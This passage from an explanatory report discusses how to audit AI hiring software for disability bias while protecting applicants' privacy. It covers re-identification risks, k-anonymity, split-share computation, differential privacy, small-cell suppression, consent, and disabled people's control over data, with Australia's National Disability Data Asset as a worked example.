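Duell-Piening notes that people use "bias" for at least three problems: inaccurate or discriminatory results, stereotypes, and the tendency of staff to defer to a computer's recommendation. More representative data mainly addresses the first, and even there, some groups may be too small or varied for a system to learn about them. Article 4a requires data collection to be strictly necessary, which an organisation will struggle to argue if the data cannot solve the problem.

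The evidence is mixed on whether adding disabled people's data to training sets helps them. Recordings of disordered speech greatly improved speech recognition for the people who made them, but extra examples of wheelchair users only made the self-driving software more confident in its mistake. A developer should therefore have evidence that the people in the new data will resemble those the system fails, not just that the data will include more disabled people.

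An audit can be useful even if more data would not fix the system, because the remedy might be to remove a time limit or stop using the software. Duell-Piening mentions Wald's proposal to personalise systems instead of classifying people. That may work better than a larger training set, but someone would still have to check whether the personalised system served disabled people as well as it served others.

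The objection about small groups does apply to audits, since an employer may never have enough deafblind applicants to calculate a useful rate. Measuring bias also doesn't oblige anyone to act. EDF complains that lawmakers made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users of AI. Under Article 4a, an employer that isn't otherwise required to test for bias could collect disability data, exposing applicants to the risk of a leak, then find a large gap and leave the software unchanged.

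### How three traits can identify one person

Suppose an auditor removes the names from the file of 5,000 applicants but keeps each person's sex, age group, type of disability, test score and hiring decision. Twenty-five applicants are deaf. Ten of them are women, and only one of those women is over 55. A colleague who knows that a deaf woman of 58 applied can find her row and read her test score.

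The same details reveal much less about a non-disabled woman. If 40% of the 4,500 non-disabled applicants are women, and a tenth of those women are over 55, she shares the traits in her row with 179 others. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) calculates the chance of identification as one divided by the number of people in the group, which gives 1 in 180 for the non-disabled woman and 1 in 1 for the deaf woman. Duell-Piening warns that migration background, sexual orientation and disability may together be enough to identify someone.

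The *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) stress that an intruder can name the person in a unique row only by linking it to an outside source. A colleague who knows only that a deaf woman of 58 lives nearby cannot be sure that she applied. But a larger dataset may not protect people with rare conditions. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) explains that the risk of reidentification also depends on how rare someone's traits are in the wider population, and gives brain tumours as an example.

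Published totals can also expose people. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) tested whether an attacker could rebuild individual records from census tables and match them to people by block, sex and age group. The most vulnerable people were the only people of their sex and age group on their block and differed from their neighbours in race or ethnicity. An attacker who guessed their race from their neighbours' would have been wrong, so the correct matches came from the published data. The study did not cover disability, but a disabled person whose neighbours are mostly non-disabled could be exposed in the same way.

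Free-text answers can also reveal who wrote them. Lermen and colleagues used a language model to match pseudonymous accounts and found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. Their AI agent also identified people from interviews they had given to a research project. An auditor who lets applicants describe a disability in their own words should therefore replace the descriptions with broad categories before sharing the file.

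K-anonymity, a common defence against re-identification, merges categories until every person shares their recorded traits with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5 and only three applicants are deafblind, the auditor must merge them with another group, perhaps all deaf applicants. The audit could then miss a barrier that affects only people who can use neither captions nor audio. Morris warns in *AI and Accessibility* that k-anonymity may not protect small disability groups, and that the risk of being identified gives people a reason to withhold their data.

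Disabled people differ in how much they worry about re-identification. In *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023), most of the blind participants had little or no concern about it. The paper contrasts this with other researchers' findings of more concern among people with less apparent disabilities, such as ADHD. Someone whose colleagues already know about their disability has less to lose from disclosure, so an auditor should not assume that safeguards acceptable to blind volunteers will satisfy people with a psychiatric disability.

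Duell-Piening notes that a separate EU proposal, the data omnibus, would change how the GDPR treats identifiability and pseudonymised data. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page. If the final law treats fewer coded records as personal data, the files that auditors use could lose some protection.

### Who holds the answers

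Safeguards work better for audits than for training. People can sometimes extract personal data from a trained model, so deleting the original dataset may not remove the risk. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) found that, among models trained with privacy protection, the risk differed more between groups than earlier tests had shown. An auditor can avoid the risk of extraction by never giving the disability labels to a model.

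The employer does not need to hold the disability labels. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a design developed with a European job platform that has over 10 million candidates. An independent organisation asks candidates for sensitive data after they learn the result of their application. The employer takes no part, and the organisation may use the answers only to monitor fairness. The researchers argue that people can consent more freely this way than when an employer asks. A design based on consent under the GDPR should also avoid relying on Article 4a, which bars organisations from passing disability data to other parties.

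Waiting until after the decision protects applicants from pressure but can distort the results. In the earlier example, the software advances 50 of 500 disabled applicants and 900 of 4,500 others, an impact ratio of 0.50. If 60% of the successful applicants answer the survey and only 30% of the rejected ones do, the auditor will see the following:

| Applicants | Advanced and answered | Rejected and answered | Apparent selection rate |
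|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 30 | 135 | 18.2% |
| Not disabled | 540 | 1,080 | 33.3% |

The apparent ratio is 0.55. The employer knows how many people it advanced and rejected, so the auditor can correct the ratio by giving each rejected respondent twice the weight of a successful one. But this fails if rejected disabled applicants are less willing to answer than other rejected applicants.

An outside organisation is also another place from which data can leak. With joint computation, or multi-party computation, two organisations can calculate group totals without either holding a readable list of disabled applicants. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, describe a version that splits each answer in two. A computer codes "disabled" as 1 and "not disabled" as 0, then picks a secret random number for each person.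 It adds that number to the answer to make one share, and subtracts it from the answer to make the other. For three applicants whom the software advanced, the shares might be:

| Applicant | Answer | Random number | Employer's share | Outside organisation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 38 | −36 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| C | 1 | 85 | 86 | −84 |
| Total | 2 | | 136 | −132 |

The employer cannot tell from the share of 38 whether applicant A is disabled, because an answer of 0 and a random number of 38 would give the same share. But the two totals add up to 4, and half of that is 2, which is the number of disabled people who advanced. Repeating this for all applicants gives the selection rate. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used joint computation to measure pay gaps by gender and race.

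The method gives exact totals, which are useful for small groups but not necessarily safe to publish. If the software rejected the only deafblind applicant, a published total of zero accepted deafblind applicants would reveal that. The auditor also cannot check individual answers for mistakes. In the version He and colleagues describe, the outside organisation handles each answer before splitting it, so applicants must still trust that organisation not to keep a copy.

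He and colleagues also asked 833 job seekers in Europe which designs they would accept. People put the type of information and the privacy protection first when they ranked the features directly, but the fairness goal and payment mattered more when they chose between imaginary schemes. They preferred split storage to anonymisation alone, and trusted research centres more than companies. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was not specifically of disabled people, so disabled applicants might choose differently. The results still support EDF's demand for fair compensation, and they suggest that clearly explaining what the audit is for may persuade more people than a long explanation of encryption.

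### Deletion, hidden figures and added noise

Deleting the answers after an audit limits what a later leak can expose. If the answers are split between two organisations, either one can make them unreadable by destroying its shares. Deletion also prevents anyone from checking the result later, so the organisations could first keep the shares for a short, fixed period in which an outside reviewer can repeat the calculation.

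EDF argues that a ban on re-use is not enough unless someone also checks that the data is deleted. It adds that the same EU reform made these checks harder, because equality bodies must now request documents under the AI Act through a market surveillance authority instead of directly from the company. Those authorities specialise in product rules, not discrimination.

Auditors can also hide the figures for groups below a minimum size, a method called small-cell suppression. But if only one group is hidden, readers may be able to work out its figures from the total. Suppose an employer reports that the software advanced 50 of 500 disabled applicants, and publishes results for every type of disability except deafblindness. If each person appears under one type and the published groups add up to 50 of 497, readers can tell that three deafblind people applied and the software rejected them all.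 To prevent this, the auditor must hide at least one more group or merge some.

This can conceal the worst disparities from the public. A possible compromise is to publish the figures that are safe to release and give the full table to a small oversight panel or regulator that must keep it confidential. Then someone other than the employer can ask why the software rejected all three.

Under **differential privacy**, the auditor adds random noise to each result so that changing one person's data can change the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε (ε is epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 0.1 about 1.1.

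Changing one person's hiring decision changes the number advanced by at most one. For a count like this, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 / ε people. In a group of *n* people, the selection rate therefore typically shifts by:

√2 / (ε × n)

| Group size | Typical shift at ε = 1 | Typical shift at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4.9 points | 49 points |
| 500 | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
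| 4,500 | 0.03 points | 0.3 points |

For the 29 Black women who disclosed a disability in the earlier example, noise at ε = 1 is tolerable. It raises the margin of error from nearly 15 points to about 17, so most of the error still comes from the small sample. At ε = 0.1, the noise typically amounts to 14 people, which makes the result useless for this group, though the same setting would still give a usable rate for the full group of 500 disabled applicants.

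These figures treat the group's size as public. Hiding whether a particular woman belongs to the group would require adding noise to the size too. An auditor who publishes results for several overlapping groups must also divide the total ε among them, which increases the noise in each result.

Larger audits can use stronger privacy protection and still produce reliable statistics. He and colleagues report that audit statistics with added noise were reliable in tests at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, or about 0.05 with more than 5,000. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) calculates that a group of 100 has ten times as much relative noise as a group of 10,000. With the simple method above, the difference would be a factor of 100. With both methods, the added noise makes the figures least accurate for the smallest groups.

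When auditing small groups, it may be better to limit who can see exact results. *Access Denied* (2025) suggests that trusted third parties, such as regulators or non-profits, could reduce the conflict between privacy and reliable audits. This replaces part of the mathematical guarantee of privacy with trust in an institution.

### Consent and the right to refuse

The human rights objection to collecting disability data applies even if the data is secure. Duell-Piening describes services that demand irrelevant personal information from people who have no alternative. The UN convention protects disabled people's freedom to make their own choices, and she argues that this includes deciding whether to disclose a disability. Many have good reasons not to disclose one, so a comprehensive dataset may be impossible without coercion.

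A developer who believes a system needs representative training data has an incentive to discourage people from refusing to share their data, or to use it without asking. An auditor can accept refusals and report the uncertainty they cause, so nobody has to disclose a disability against their will.

Article 4a does not require applicants to answer questions, but it makes it possible for an employer to analyse disability information it already holds, such as quota records, without asking the people concerned. EDF's objection is strongest here, because they gave the information for another purpose. The best argument for the permission is that an employer could otherwise escape scrutiny whenever too few people consented. That may justify using existing records when an employer has seriously tried to ask and too few people replied, but not skipping the question because using a database is easier.

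### Giving disabled people control

Consent lets people refuse to answer, but it gives them no say over what is asked, who sees the data or what happens to the findings. Zhuang and Goggin argue for "disability data justice", in which disabled people help govern, control and analyse data about themselves. Duell-Piening cites the convention's requirement that states closely consult and actively involve disabled people in decisions that affect them.

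Disabled people often have little influence over the data they supply. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Cripping AI* that AI projects often limit them to providing training data or feedback on a finished system. Developers of sign language software, for example, have long relied on recordings of interpreters, many of whom are hearing. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% could fully understand the interpreting on television. An audit that treated such interpreting as the correct answer could give a high score to software whose signing deaf people cannot understand.

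Speech data has a similar problem. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 28,000 podcast clips featuring people who stutter. The backgrounds of the people who labelled the clips are unclear. Another dataset had one person who stutters on its quality control team. In response, the project wrote its labelling guidelines with people who stutter.

Australia has tried shared control on a national scale. Its National Disability Data Asset links government records, with names removed, to study how disabled people use services and what happens to them. Its charter (National Disability Data Asset, 2025) prohibits using the linked data to identify people, change an individual's funding or run automated enforcement, but does not rule out research trials of enforcement tools. The permitted uses can change only if most members of a disability community committee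 find the change acceptable. The National Disability Data Asset Council's *2024–2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes how the system worked in its first full year.

| Decision | Role of disabled people | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Disabled people, their representatives and data experts designed "disability flags" to identify people in the records | Analysts had used the flags for three national health measures |
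| Access | A panel of five people from outside government, with disability and data expertise and links to the disability community, reviews each proposal for possible harm | Researchers had made seven requests, with none yet approved or refused |
| Publication | Every approved project must publish some findings in accessible formats | No approved project existed |

Disability community members hold three of the council's 12 seats, which gives them more than consultation but less than full control. Governments hold six seats and outside experts hold three. ANZSOG (2025), a case study from a school of government, notes that the pilot-phase council had no government members but could only advise ministers. Zhuang and Goggin cite a report in which disabled people supported the asset but wanted disabled leadership and a continuing role in its daily operation.

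The charter sets a target for disability organisations to sponsor at least one in five projects. Five of the first seven requests came from universities, two from the Australian government and none from disability organisations. Only governments and researchers at Australian universities may analyse individual records, so a disability organisation needs one of them as a partner. The council reported no data breaches, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards work because no research project had yet received approval. The council blamed legal difficulties with data sharing for much of the delay. The National Disability Data Asset website has since announced the first findings from a project.

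The flags also miss many people. According to the National Disability Data Asset's own website, they poorly represent older people, people with low support needs and people who pay for private support. Disabled people helped design the flags but could not add information missing from government records.

The asset is used to study public services and was not built to audit hiring software. Its ban on identifying or contacting people would also prevent an auditor from interviewing a sample of them to check the labels. An employer could still adopt much of its approach by asking a paid panel of disabled people to approve the survey questions, the list of people with access to the data, and the public report. The panel should be independent of the employer and able to stop the audit before the survey goes out. If it disagrees with the employer's explanation of a disparity, it should be able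 to publish its own, using only figures that do not identify anyone.
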